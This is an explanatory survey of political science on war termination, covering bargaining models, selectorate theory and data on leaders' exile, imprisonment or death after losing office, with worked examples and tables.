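# Leaders' personal survival and gambling for resurrection in the ending of wars

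## Why a leader and a country can want different endings to a war

In political science, war termination is the study of how, when and on what terms wars end. Much of the theory treats each state at war as a single actor with one set of interests. Chiozza and Goemans (2004), in *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, noted a marked shift in the field toward studying leaders. A leader usually wants to stay in office and may face exile, prison or death after losing it. A leader facing that prospect may fight on when the country would do better to settle, or may give up something that belongs to the country in return for personal safety.

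Neither choice serves the country, and the easiest way to see why is to start with a theory of war that leaves leaders out.

### War as bargaining

Most formal work on war starts from a puzzle that *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) put into its standard form. War destroys lives and wealth, and both governments know beforehand that it will. Whatever result the fighting produces, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it at the outset and avoiding those losses. A good explanation of war therefore has to identify what stops them from agreeing.

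In his illustration, states A and B have to divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each side, half of the $100 minus the $20 cost. Neither should accept less than $30 in negotiation, but any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The bargaining range is this set of settlements that both sides prefer to further fighting. It is $40 wide, the combined cost of the war, because that is what the two sides save by not fighting. In general, if A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as fractions of the stake, the range for A's share runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.

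A change in military fortunes shifts the range of settlements both sides would accept but does not eliminate it. If A's chance of victory drops to one in five, war is worth nothing to A and $60 to B, so both would still accept any split that leaves A with between $0 and $40. A losing state should expect a bad settlement, but it should still be able to reach one.

Fearon was writing about how wars begin, but his reasoning also applies at any later point in a war, because a settlement still prevents further deaths and spending. Nothing the governments do next can recover the lives and money already lost.

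### Why states keep fighting

Private information is one standard reason why governments fail to settle within the range. Each government knows things about its own forces, plans and willingness to fight that the other does not. Suppose A and B are each sure of winning. Each then values the war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Fearon points out that ignorance alone does not explain this, because governments can talk to each other. But a government bargaining for better terms has a reason to claim it is strong whether or not it is, so its opponent has little reason to believe the claim.

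The other standard reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal that would suit both sides fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. No court or police force has the power to make states keep such a deal.

Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that private information explains long wars poorly. After a few years of fighting, each side usually has a fair idea of what the other can do and how much it will bear, so if ignorance were the obstacle, the war should end about then. Wars between states are rarely long. In the counts Powell cites, 78 of them between 1816 and 1985 lasted about fifteen months on average, and only 13 went on for three years or more. Of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, however, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten.

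Powell adds the case of Britain in 1939, when the government grew more certain over the year of what Hitler wanted. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote to the prime minister that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if his aim was really to annex land in the East. Greater certainty brought war closer, but in the usual information models it should have led to a deal, because a government that knows the least its opponent will accept always prefers conceding that to fighting.

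His own explanation rests mainly on large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is weak now but expects to be strong soon has to offer its opponent a deal that depends partly on promises about the future, when it will have little reason to keep them. The opponent foresees this and fights while it still has the advantage. This happens only if the shift is large compared with what war would destroy. In the simplest version of the model, with very patient states and a war that would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the declining side fights if it expects the other's chance of victory to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

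*Long Wars* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2023) challenges the view that private information stops mattering so early in a war. It models a government that makes offers to a rebel group without knowing whether the group is strong or weak. Either side may collapse at any moment, and a weak group is more likely to collapse than a strong one. The government can make offers as often as it likes, and any deal is binding, so there is no commitment problem over future terms. Fighting can still continue because a strong group would rather fight than take a low offer, and a government that thinks the group is probably weak would rather fight than make a high one. Only the group's survival in the field can change the government's mind, and that takes time. This qualifies Powell's argument, but only to a limited extent. The theorem guarantees some chance of continued fighting only up to a date that depends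 on how quickly the two sides wear out, and it does not contradict the observation that sides that have been enemies for several years tend to know each other well.

### The leader as the country's agent

Everything so far treats the state as one actor that both makes the decision and bears the consequences. Fearon chose this simplification deliberately. In a footnote, he set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he added that he thought such cases very important in practice.

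Economists describe a population and its leader as principal and agent, meaning that the population has an interest at stake and the leader makes decisions on its behalf. A client and a lawyer have the same relationship. A lawyer who bills by the hour may sincerely want to win the case and still be slower than the client to favor a settlement. In a war, what a leader personally stands to gain or lose may differ a great deal from what the country does.

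In *Political Bias and War* (2007), Jackson and Morelli measure the difference between a leader's incentives and the country's with a ratio they call political bias. It is the decision-maker's share of a war's gains divided by their share of what is at risk. A leader with a ratio of one weighs the war as the country would. If both leaders have a ratio of one, and the countries can make payments to each other and hold each other to the resulting deal, war never happens in the model. If the ratio is high enough on one or both sides, in some cases no payment can prevent war, even though both governments know the odds exactly. Bargaining can therefore fail without private information or broken promises between states.

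In the $100 example, suppose first that A's leader bears none of the $20 cost of fighting. War is then worth $50 to the leader, who rejects any split that gives A less than that. B will still not let A have more than $70, so the range of splits both sides will accept shrinks from $30–$70 for A to $50–$70.

Now suppose instead that the leader counts the country's costs in full but also has something personal to lose. A settlement on disappointing terms might bring a trial, and so might defeat. Put both in the same dollars, and let victory carry no penalty. Settling brings its personal cost for certain, while fighting on brings the personal cost of defeat only half the time. The least that the leader will accept for A is therefore $30, plus the personal cost of settling, minus half the personal cost of defeat. With invented figures:

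| A's leader | Personal cost of settling | Personal cost of defeat | Least the leader accepts for A | Shares for A that B and the leader both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has no personal stake | $0 | $0 | $30 | $30 to $70 |
| Expects a moderate penalty either way | $50 | $50 | $55 | $55 to $70 |
| Expects a severe penalty either way | $90 | $90 | $75 | None |
| Expects a severe penalty for defeat, but near-safety after a settlement | $10 | $90 | $0 | $0 to $70 |

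The leader who expects a severe penalty either way keeps the war going even though the two countries still have a $40 bargaining range. A settlement means certain ruin for this leader and war offers an even chance of escape, so even someone with no taste for risk would fight on. Fearon compared a leader who likes to gamble on war to a compulsive gambler and doubted that many had existed, with Hitler as a possible exception. Political scientists call it gambling for resurrection when a leader fights on for only a slim chance of escape.

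The range of possible settlements disappears only if the leader's extra personal cost of settling exceeds $40, the total that both countries would save by stopping. One person's fate can outweigh the cost of a war because the leader is the one comparing them. If the leader also ignores the public's $20, a personal cost above $20 is enough for the leader to refuse every offer.

A leader's private stake may help the country if it narrows the range of acceptable settlements without eliminating it. B has to offer A at least $55 to satisfy the leader who expects a moderate penalty, and it would rather do so than fight. Jackson and Morelli find the same thing in their model. In one example, two countries are equally rich, but one has an unbiased leader and the other has a leader with a bias of three. The country with the unbiased leader pays a tenth of its wealth to avoid war. Citizens may thus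 have a reason to choose a leader who is hard to satisfy, but if both leaders in the example have a bias of three, war is unavoidable.

Powell has a model that explains why people at home may fail to compensate the leader for making peace, even though peace saves $40 that could be used to do so. The model fits the same example if victory now leaves A with $60 of the $100 and defeat leaves it with nothing, so that war is again worth $30 on average. Suppose A's ruling faction keeps 80 percent of the country's resources while it governs and 20 percent while its rivals do. Suppose also that it has a 10 percent chance of staying in power after a settlement and a 90 percent chance after a victory. It can then expect 26 percent of whatever a settlement brings and 74 percent of what is left after a victory. War is worth about $22 to the faction, while the best settlement B would grant, $70 for A,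 is worth about $18, so the faction fights.

The ruling faction's rivals would promise it a bigger share in exchange for peace, and both factions would gain from almost any reasonable settlement. But once the rivals govern, they have no reason to hand over more than the 20 percent. This commitment problem inside the country is worse for a single person than for a faction, because a former ruler with no army and no office has little means of enforcing a promise of safety.

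### Fighting on and selling out

The last leader in the table faces the same penalty for defeat as the one who refuses every offer. The only difference is that a settlement is nearly safe for the last leader, perhaps because the enemy or a third country has offered a comfortable exile. That leader will accept any settlement, even one that leaves A with nothing, although A's population would do better to fight than to take less than $30. This is a private deal, in which the leader gives up something that belongs to the state in return for personal safety, wealth or position.

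Such bargains have a long history. Fearon cites the historian Paul Schroeder's judgement that patronage and bribery were a major part of eighteenth-century international relations, and notes that princes of earlier periods often bought, sold and partitioned land. Nationalism has made it harder for modern leaders to trade territory, because people at home object, but it has done less to stop leaders from wanting to.

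Leaders can put themselves ahead of the country either by prolonging a losing war or by making a private deal. A leader who demands more than the country needs makes the war last longer than the country would choose, while a private deal may end it sooner, on terms the country would have refused. Jackson and Morelli allow for both in principle. They note that a leader who risks losing office after a lost war may give too much weight to the costs of war, which puts the bias below one and makes the leader more cautious than the country. Yet fear of losing office is also the usual explanation for leaders who refuse to stop fighting.

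Fear therefore explains very little by itself, because it can account for a leader's decision to fight on or to surrender a province for a villa abroad. To be worth testing, a theory has to specify in advance when each occurs. In the example, the answer depends on how the leader's personal fate after a settlement compares with the fate they can expect from fighting on. For real leaders, that comparison depends first on the people who can remove them.

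## Selectorate theory and what a leader owes to supporters in wartime

Selectorate theory is the best-known account of how the people who can remove a leader influence what the leader does. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed it in the 1990s and set it out in their book *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They assume that leaders want to stay in office, if only because they can do little else in politics without it. They combine that assumption with two numbers that describe a country's political institutions to derive predictions about corruption, public spending and war.

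### The selectorate and the winning coalition

The selectorate is everyone with some formal say in who leads the country. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The theory's two variables are the sizes of these groups, S and W. In a modern democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the voting rules determine W. For example, a prime minister in a two-party parliamentary system needs just over half the votes in just over half the districts, so W is about a quarter of the voters. In a one-party state, the selectorate may consist of party members, and W may be a small group of officials and officers.

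A leader holds the coalition together by spending the government's budget on public goods, which benefit everyone in the country, and private goods, which go only to the leader's supporters. National security and the rule of law are public goods, while bribes, monopolies and jobs for friends are private ones. The leader can keep any money left over.

The best mix of public and private goods depends on how many supporters the leader has to satisfy. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) show this in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* with the example of a leader who has $1,000 to spend. Spending it all on a public good would give everyone in the country a benefit worth $20. Spending it all on private goods would give each supporter $100 if the leader needs only ten of them, but just $10 if the leader needs a hundred. Supporters therefore prefer private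 goods when the leader needs fewer than fifty of them, and the public good when the leader needs more.

Most policies combine public and private goods. A defense contract may make everyone safer, but it also enriches the contractor. A leader can put the contract out to public bid or give it to a crony.

### Why supporters stay loyal

In the model, a challenger appears in every round and tries to assemble a winning coalition that includes at least one of the leader's supporters. The challenger can promise to spend the entire budget on the coalition's members. The leader wants to keep some of the money and can still win, because the challenger's promise is good for only one round.

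A challenger who takes power will learn which members of the selectorate are congenial and trustworthy, and will rebuild the coalition around them. The current leader has already done this. A supporter who defects therefore gets one large reward, followed by only a W in S chance of a regular place in the new coalition. The challenger would gain by promising defectors a permanent place but cannot make them believe it, and this commitment problem protects the current leader.

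A simplified version of the model shows how much the leader saves. Suppose the budget is 100 a year, the coalition has 10 members, all spending is on private goods, and supporters value each year at 90 percent of the year before. A defector gets 10 at once. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, the defector then has a 1 percent chance of a regular place. The leader can match that offer by paying each supporter about 1 a year, which leaves about 90 for the leader. If the selectorate has only 20 members, a defector has an even chance of a regular place, and the leader has to pay each supporter about 1.8. In general, the leader's yearly bill is *R*(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *δW*/*S*), where *R* is the budget and *δ* is the value supporters put on next year relative to this one.

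In the full model, public goods give the size of the winning coalition (W) a further effect. When W is large, the leader spends mostly on public goods, which former supporters still enjoy, so they lose little by being outside the coalition. Loyalty is therefore strongest when W is small and the selectorate (S) is large, as in a dictatorship with a mass party and a tiny inner circle.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find, to their surprise, that patient supporters get less from the leader. These supporters care more about future payments, which the leader can promise more credibly than a challenger can. If supporters in the example valued next year's payments only half as much as this year's, the total the leader has to pay with a selectorate of 1,000 would rise from about 10 to about 50. For much the same reason, the leader should have to pay more to supporters who doubt that the leader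 will last long enough to keep paying them. *Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (2018) applies this reasoning to leaders who are ill and may not last. The same reasoning could also apply to a leader whose army is collapsing.

### What the theory predicts about war

Victory in war is largely a public good, since the whole population shares in the security it brings. But the money spent on the army could have gone to the leader's coalition of supporters. Suppose the leader has a budget of 100 to divide among the coalition. Spending 50 of it on the war raises the chance of victory from 0.4 to 0.8, and victory is worth 1 to each member.

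| For each member of the coalition | Coalition of 10 | Coalition of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Private goods given up if the leader spends 50 on the war | 5 | 0.05 |
| Expected gain from the better chance of victory | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Net effect of the extra spending | −4.6 | +0.35 |

Even if both leaders were equally patriotic, trying harder to win would anger the small coalition's members and please the large coalition's. Supporters gain from the extra effort once the coalition has more than 125 members, because each member's share of the 50 is then below 0.4.

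With the same figures, the two leaders face different dangers after a defeat. To make up for the lost victory, a leader would have to pay each supporter 1. That comes to 10 for a coalition of 10, which the budget can cover, but for a coalition of 1,000 it comes to ten times the entire budget. The leader of a large coalition therefore has no good substitute for winning and should be reluctant to start a war without a very good chance of victory. The leader of a small coalition can accept worse odds and can more often survive losing, as long as the payments continue.

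*Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset* (Valenzuela Correa and Smith, 2025) gives examples of a leader who lost office after a military failure and one who kept it. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the failed attempt to retake the Suez Canal in 1956. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990 and suffered a humiliating defeat by an American-led coalition, but his core supporters stayed loyal and crushed the uprisings at home.

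By this reasoning, when a war is going badly, the leader of a large coalition has more reason to commit extra resources, while the leader of a small one is freer to accept defeat. This is nearly the opposite of the common view that dictators are afraid to stop fighting a losing war.

The prediction about surviving defeat has a weaker basis in the formal theory than the one about effort. In the 2002 model, the leader always beats the challenger, so no leader loses office. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues only speculate from the model about tenure. They suppose that a leader who has kept back part of the budget can use it to retain supporters in a crisis, and leaders with small coalitions and large selectorates keep back the most.

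The effort prediction also depends on what victory brings. In the example, victory is worth 1 to each supporter, however many there are. Suppose it instead brings plunder worth 100 in total, which the leader divides among the coalition's W members. The extra spending then costs each member 50/W and gains each member 40/W. It is therefore not worthwhile for a coalition of any size, though it would be for all of them if the plunder were worth 200. Small-coalition leaders should therefore hold back mainly in wars over things that their supporters cannot divide.

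Political scientists took particular interest in these predictions because they offered an explanation of the democratic peace, the observation that democracies rarely if ever fight each other although they do fight other states. *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues 1999) used a formal model to account for eight regularities of this kind. In the model, a democracy is an unattractive target because its leader will put extra resources into the war. Two democratic leaders in a dispute should each expect the other to try hard, so neither is confident enough of winning to choose war.

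### Evidence on tenure and war effort

In *War and the Survival of Political Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson (1995) had already studied how long leaders stayed in office after a war began, using data on states' involvement in international wars between 1816 and 1975. They fitted a Weibull regression, which estimates how long something lasts when the risk of its ending may rise or fall over time. They derived seven hypotheses and tested four, all of which the data supported.

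War put leaders at risk of losing office, and defeat and heavy losses raised that risk for every type of leader, including dictators. Long experience in office protected authoritarian leaders much more than democratic ones. Authoritarian leaders also tended to go to war later in their time in power, while democratic leaders chose wars with a lower risk of defeat.

The last result fits selectorate theory well, but it makes the prediction about surviving defeat harder to test. If democratic leaders avoid wars they might lose, few will lose one. Those who do may have been unusually reckless or unlucky, so comparing them with defeated dictators could mislead us about how defeat would affect an ordinary democratic leader.

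The four theorists later tested the war predictions on data for up to about 140 states from 1816 to 1993. They began by contrasting the military advice of Sun Tzu and Caspar Weinberger. Sun Tzu, who wrote for a monarch some 2,500 years ago, warned against raising a second levy of troops for the same war. Weinberger, the American defense secretary, said in 1984 that the United States should commit troops only wholeheartedly and with the clear intention of winning. The theorists argued that each man's advice suited the kind of leader he served, because Sun Tzu's ruler depended on a small coalition and Weinberger's president on a large one.

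The results agreed with the theory. Leaders with large coalitions were reluctant to enter wars unless the odds of winning were overwhelming, and they were also selective about lesser disputes, though less so. The odds did not affect leaders with small coalitions in this way. When a war did not end quickly, democracies increased their efforts more than autocracies did and demobilized much more slowly afterward. The theorists allow for an exception when an autocrat's hold on office has weakened badly since the start of the war, but expect this to be uncommon because defeated autocrats lose office less often than defeated democratic leaders.

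*Defense effort and institutional theories of democratic peace and victory* (2007), however, finds little evidence that large winning coalitions have the predicted effect on defense effort. Constraints on the executive are associated with greater effort in wartime, and the article credits competitive politics for democracies' ability to adjust. A leader who faces an organized opposition may have good reason to try hard in a war whatever the size of the winning coalition.

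Democracies tend to win their wars, but greater effort is only one possible explanation. *The Bar Fight Theory of International Conflict* (2015) proposes that democracies win because they fight alongside larger and more powerful groups of allies. Allies bring troops, equipment and perhaps legitimacy, so a democracy with enough of them could win regularly without trying harder than its opponents.

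### Coalition size or democracy

Countries with large winning coalitions are usually democracies, so it is hard to tell whether a result is due to W or to some other feature of democracy. The 2003 book claimed that W causes most of the effects political scientists attribute to democracy. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, objected that the book's statistics could not support this claim.

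They criticized a technique called residualization. The book's analysis first used coalition size (W) to predict how democratic each country was. It then controlled for democracy using only the residual, the part of democracy that this prediction missed. The residual is by construction uncorrelated with W, so adding it to a regression leaves the estimated effect of W the same as it would be with no control for democracy.

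Suppose W has no effect on some policy, each point of democracy raises the policy by 2, and each point of W is associated with 0.8 points of democracy. A regression that includes W and democracy would correctly give W an effect of zero. A regression that includes W and the residual, the part of democracy that W doesn't predict, would wrongly give W an effect of 1.6, because it attributes to W the whole effect of the variation that W and democracy share.

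When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy in the usual way, most of the book's important findings no longer held. In many cases W and S had no clear relationship with what leaders did, and in some the relationship was the opposite of what the theory predicts.

The four theorists replied the same year in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008). They accepted the criticism of residualization but not the conclusion that W fails to predict public goods and private benefits. They ran new tests without residualization, controlling for the elements of democracy other than W. Separating these elements makes sense because a standard democracy score partly reflects how many people choose the leader, so holding the whole score constant also removes some of the variation in W that the test needs.

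Both sides have a point, and the result can depend on which control variable is used. They debated public goods and private benefits, so the retest does not show that the war predictions hold once W is separated from the rest of democracy.

A better measure of W would help. The theorists admitted that their original measure was crude, and it drew on much the same information as a common measure of democracy. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, built a replacement from the indicators of the V-Dem project, which rates many features of countries' political systems. They compared it with eight widely used measures of regime type to see how well each accounted for 30 measures of government policy. The comparison again tested what governments provide and did not cover how they fight.

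A better indicator may not solve the problem in dictatorships. Gallagher and Hanson have questioned whether researchers can identify a selectorate or a winning coalition from an authoritarian state's formal rules. An officer with no official role in choosing the leader may still command enough troops to remove that leader.

### Objections to the model itself

Arena and Nicoletti (2014) raise a more basic objection in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, arguing that the theory's best-known predictions do not follow from its core assumptions alone. They built simpler models that keep those assumptions but drop a few other choices they consider peculiar and unjustified. These models do not clearly predict a democratic peace, and leaders in them who need broad support do not necessarily rely on public goods.

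Such leaders may instead provide more club goods, which benefit a whole group but exclude outsiders, such as a tax break for homeowners. This matters because the prediction about wartime effort depends on everyone benefiting from victory. If victory mainly benefits one region, industry or religious group, some members of a large coalition will gain nothing from it, and a leader who depends on them has less reason to devote resources to winning. Arena and Nicoletti propose a revised version of the theory in which the size of the winning coalition remains important.

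Other researchers have tried to give the theory's link to war a sounder basis. Bausch (2015), in *Democracy, war effort, and the systemic democratic peace*, wrote a computer simulation in which leaders bargain with each other, sometimes fight, distribute the winnings at home and then stand for reselection. Democratic leaders in the simulation are more accountable than autocrats, and peace between democracies emerges without being built into the rules. *Explaining patterns in the onset of interstate war* corrects a simplified selectorate model in response to Arena and Nicoletti and others, and combines it with Fearon's bargaining model. In the combined model, domestic competition for office can lead to war even when neither state has private information.

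These models show that some versions of the theory do produce the democratic peace, which answers the criticism that the idea is incoherent. Because they cannot establish that real leaders behave as assumed, the predictions about war have to be tested against data. The results so far conflict, especially on war effort.

### How time in office changes the prediction

Valenzuela Correa and Smith, building on earlier work by Melnick, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, add a leader's time in power to the theory. A new leader does not know which supporters to trust. Over time, the leader identifies and replaces uncongenial ones, and those who remain become more confident of keeping their places. Private goods then secure more loyalty, because supporters can count on receiving them.

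This matters most when the coalition is small, since private goods make up most of what supporters get. The model implies that a dictator will spend less on military and diplomatic efforts over time, because the same money buys more security when it goes to the inner circle. In one numerical version, the coalition is a tenth of the selectorate, and in each period the leader has an even chance of discovering any given uncongenial supporter. With a selectorate of size 1 and public goods that cost 1 per unit, the model's formula implies that a new leader spends about 20 percent of the budget on a dispute, and 8 percent after ten periods. If the coalition is six-tenths of the selectorate, the share falls only from 33 percent to 27 percent.

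Valenzuela Correa and Smith examined who starts militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war, rather than testing this prediction about effort. They used monthly records on the leaders of 178 countries between 1840 and 2014. Democratic and non-democratic leaders started disputes at similar rates when they first took office. The estimates imply that after ten years in power, a non-democratic leader's odds of starting a violent dispute in a given month are about two-thirds higher than at the outset, while a democratic leader's odds are about 40 percent lower. The pattern was much weaker for leaders who were the targets of disputes, as one would expect if domestic security mainly affects leaders' own decisions.

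The broad pattern held when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between countries and between years. Leaders who last a decade may still differ from those who fall early, perhaps in skill or ruthlessness, which could explain some of the trend. The study also uses a standard democracy score in place of W, so the problem Clarke and Stone identified applies here too. The results show that secure autocrats start more disputes than secure democrats, but they cannot establish that coalition size is the reason.

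### What the theory leaves out

All of this work concerns whether leaders stay in office. In the 2002 model, a leader receives the benefits of power and any unspent money for each round in office, and zero after losing it, so a prime minister who retires safely and a dictator who is executed receive the same payoff after leaving office. Valenzuela Correa and Smith also leave out any penalty that follows removal.

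That simplification does little harm in explaining how leaders divide a budget, but it matters a great deal in explaining whether they end a war. In the earlier example of states A and B, the leader's choice depended on a personal cost of up to $90, and selectorate theory has no variable for that cost. A small winning coalition may make a defeated leader less likely to lose office but make losing it far more dangerous. A dictator with a one-in-ten chance of being overthrown and executed may fear defeat more than an elected leader with an even chance of losing office and retiring on a pension.

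## What happens to leaders after they lose office

Like selectorate theory, most research since the 1950s has left out what happens to leaders after they lose office, and has assumed that leaders choose whatever policies keep them in office longest. *War and the Fate of Regimes* (Bueno de Mesquita, Siverson and Woller 1992) was one exception, which examined whether wars led to violent changes of regime at home.

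In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans (2008) separately measured leaders' chance of losing office and what happened to them afterward. He used records on 2,130 leaders from 164 countries who held power between 1919 and 2003, and sorted them by how they left. Regular removal follows the country's rules or conventions, as in an election defeat, a term limit or voluntary retirement. Irregular removal breaks those rules, usually by force, as in a coup, a revolt or a foreign invasion. About 8 percent of leaders suffered exile, prison or death within a year of a regular removal, compared with 80 percent after an irregular one.

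With a gap that wide, a leader who cares about personal safety may choose differently from one who cares only about staying in power. Suppose, in a made-up example, that settling a war on poor terms carries a 20 percent chance of regular removal and a 40 percent chance of irregular removal, because the treaty would anger the army. Fighting on carries a 60 percent chance of regular removal and a 5 percent chance of irregular removal. Settling gives the leader a better chance of keeping office, 40 percent against 35. But at Goemans's rates of punishment, it carries a 34 percent chance of exile, prison or death, against 9 percent for fighting on.

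### The Archigos data

Goemans's records are part of the Archigos project, named after a Greek term for a ruler. *Introducing Archigos*, by Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, describes a version that covers 188 countries from 1875 to 2004.

The coders first had to decide who actually ruled. They normally chose the prime minister in a parliamentary system, the president in a presidential one and the party chairman in a communist state, but if someone else held power, they chose that person instead. Archigos counts Rafael Trujillo as the leader of the Dominican Republic between 1938 and 1942, for example, although he was not president in those years.

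A coup by domestic forces counts as a domestic removal even if people know or suspect that a foreign government organized it, as with Mossadegh in Iran and Allende in Chile. Only direct action by another state, such as a successful invasion, counts as removal by that state. The coders also recorded who was responsible for 501 irregular removals after 1918. The military carried out 260 of them, rebels 54, foreign states 45, popular protesters 31 and lone assassins 24. Other government figures or rivals within a military regime carried out most of the rest.

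Archigos records a leader's post-exit fate as the worst thing that happened to them within a year of leaving office: exile, imprisonment, death or none of these. Refuge in a foreign embassy counts as exile, and house arrest counts as imprisonment. The one-year limit makes it more likely that the punishment was for conduct in office rather than afterward, but it leaves out later punishment. Archigos lists Augusto Pinochet of Chile as unpunished, although British police arrested him in London in 1998, eight years after he gave up the presidency.

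### Fates after regular and irregular removal

The table sets Goemans's results beside those from the longer Archigos series, which separates removal by another state from removal by domestic opponents.

| How the leader lost office | Leaders with a known fate | No punishment | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular, 1919–2003 | 1,298 | 92% | 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Irregular, 1919–2003 | 473 | 20% | 41% | 22% | 18% |
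| Regular, 1875–2004 | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Irregular, by domestic opponents, 1875–2004 | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Deposed by another state, 1875–2004 | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |

Goemans's online manuscript gives two totals for irregular removals, 478 in a footnote and 477 elsewhere. The second total fits his overall count of 1,973 exits and must include the 43 leaders whom foreign forces deposed. The table has only 473 because data on the fates of a few leaders are missing.

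Exile is the most common punishment, but it includes leaders who chose to flee, some of whom lived well afterward. Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa built a separate dataset on exiles for *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders* (2022) because exile, unlike prison or execution, need not end badly. Even when exile is not counted, 40 percent of the irregularly removed leaders in Goemans's data went to prison or met a violent death, compared with 2.5 percent of those who left by regular means.

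Assassination might also inflate the figures, since the same act removes the leader and determines the leader's fate, but lone assassins killed too few leaders to matter much. If all 24 of their victims are among the dead in Goemans's table, excluding them lowers the share of leaders punished after irregular removal from 80 to 79 percent.

For most of this period, leaders had more reason to fear death at the hands of compatriots than of foreign enemies (see the last two rows of the table). Domestic opponents killed about a fifth of the leaders they overthrew. Of the 72 leaders whom other states deposed, only one died by violence within a year, though more than three-quarters went into exile or prison. These numbers are small, and leaders who expected death may have fled before the invaders reached them.

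Newer data have not changed this picture much. Archigos now runs to the end of 2015. The *Archigos* page of peacesciencer, a software package for conflict research, lists 3,409 records in this version, up from 3,025 in the version that stopped in 2004. Even if every added leader, and everyone still in office in 2004, had lost power irregularly and gone unharmed, the share punished after irregular removal would still be 43 percent. The *Codebook* for Leader Survival Data (Chatterton, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) documents a newer dataset that reaches back to 1789 and could add many more wars to the analysis.

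### Measuring two risks at once

The rates of punishment explain why leaders should care how they leave office. To connect these rates with war, Goemans also had to estimate how victory and defeat change the chance of each kind of removal.

Goemans used a competing-risks model, which medical researchers use when patients may die of more than one disease. If a patient in a study of heart disease and cancer dies of cancer after six years, the researchers know that heart disease had not killed the patient by then, but not when it would have. They therefore use those six years to estimate the risk of heart disease and then drop the patient from that calculation. Similarly, when a prime minister lost an election after six years, Goemans used those years to estimate the risk of a coup and treated what would have happened later as unknown.

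This method estimates the risks of regular and irregular removal separately at each point in a leader's time in office. The estimates account for regime type, civil war, economic conditions, the leader's age and how the leader came to power. An extra term accounts for countries where leaders are unusually safe or at risk for reasons the other variables don't capture.

The method assumes that the two risks are independent, so a change in one does not alter the other. Goemans ran two statistical tests, and both supported this assumption. It is still open to doubt, because a president who hears that officers are planning a coup may resign first, and the data then record a regular removal.

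A comparison with the usual approach shows the benefit of separating the risks. In *International Conflict and the Tenure of Leaders*, Chiozza and Goemans had grouped nearly all removals together. They asked in their subtitle whether war is still inefficient after the fact, as Fearon's argument requires, when it is judged by the leader's tenure instead of the country's welfare. In Goemans's version of the grouped model, a lost war roughly doubles the risk of losing office in the year of the defeat, but that figure averages two very different effects.

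### What defeat and victory do

Defeat in war multiplies a leader's risk of irregular removal by about eight in the year it happens, but has no clear effect on the risk of regular removal. Goemans set up the model so that the effect fades, and the multiple falls to a little under three the next year and to two the year after. One sentence in the online manuscript mistakenly describes defeat as *decreasing* the risk of irregular removal, but the estimate is positive and the paper's conclusion lists defeat in an international conflict among the things that raise the risk.

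Goemans had expected this result. Officers who have lost a war may face a reorganization of the army, the end of their careers and a peace treaty that restricts the armed forces. A coup may let them prevent all of this. Defeat also makes it easier for a leader's opponents to work together, since each can assume that many others now think the leader incompetent, and gives them good reason to act immediately rather than wait for an election. Goemans's examples include King Constantine I of Greece, who lost his throne after the disastrous war with Turkey, and two Bolivian presidents. Daniel Salamanca's own generals deposed him during the Chaco War with Paraguay, and José Luis Tejada Sorzano lost power after it.

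Victory improves a leader's chances of staying in office much less than defeat harms them. Winning a war may reduce the risk of regular removal, but the evidence is weak, and voters removed Winston Churchill and George H. W. Bush soon after they had won. The estimated effect of victory on irregular removal is large but very uncertain. The manuscript prints a standard error of 0.018 for this estimate, which must be a misprint, since an error that small would make the effect almost certain. Draws have no clear effect on either kind of removal. On these estimates, a leader who is losing a war would be much safer if he could secure a draw, and winning would add little to that safety.

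Starting a conflict, whatever its result, cuts a leader's risk of irregular removal to about a third of the peacetime level in the year the conflict begins. Goemans suggests that this is because the men most likely to organize a coup are away at the front. He describes how Idi Amin of Uganda faced a revolt in 1978 by two regiments loyal to his deputy, whom he had been trying to push aside. Amin suppressed the revolt and sent troops into Tanzania after the survivors. When Tanzanian forces recaptured the area, they found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers and concluded that these were mutineers whom Amin's men had executed and left to look like battle casualties. Tanzania's army drove Amin into exile the next year. If war protects leaders by keeping dangerous officers busy, they have reason to fear even a settlement on good terms, because peace brings those officers home.

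The next table gives Goemans's estimates for leaders who came to power irregularly, comparing those who stayed at peace with those who started a war in their first year and lost it. A mixed regime falls between democracy and full dictatorship, with some repression and some organized opposition. A transitional regime is moving from one system to another.

| Regime | Irregular removal within one year, at peace | Within one year, after starting and losing a war | Within five years, at peace | Within five years, after starting and losing a war |
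|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary democracy | 3% | 9% | 8% | 19% |
| Presidential democracy | 6% | 15% | 14% | 30% |
| Autocracy | 9% | 24% | 21% | 43% |
| Mixed regime | 15% | 37% | 33% | 62% |
| Transitional regime | 16% | 40% | 36% | 66% |

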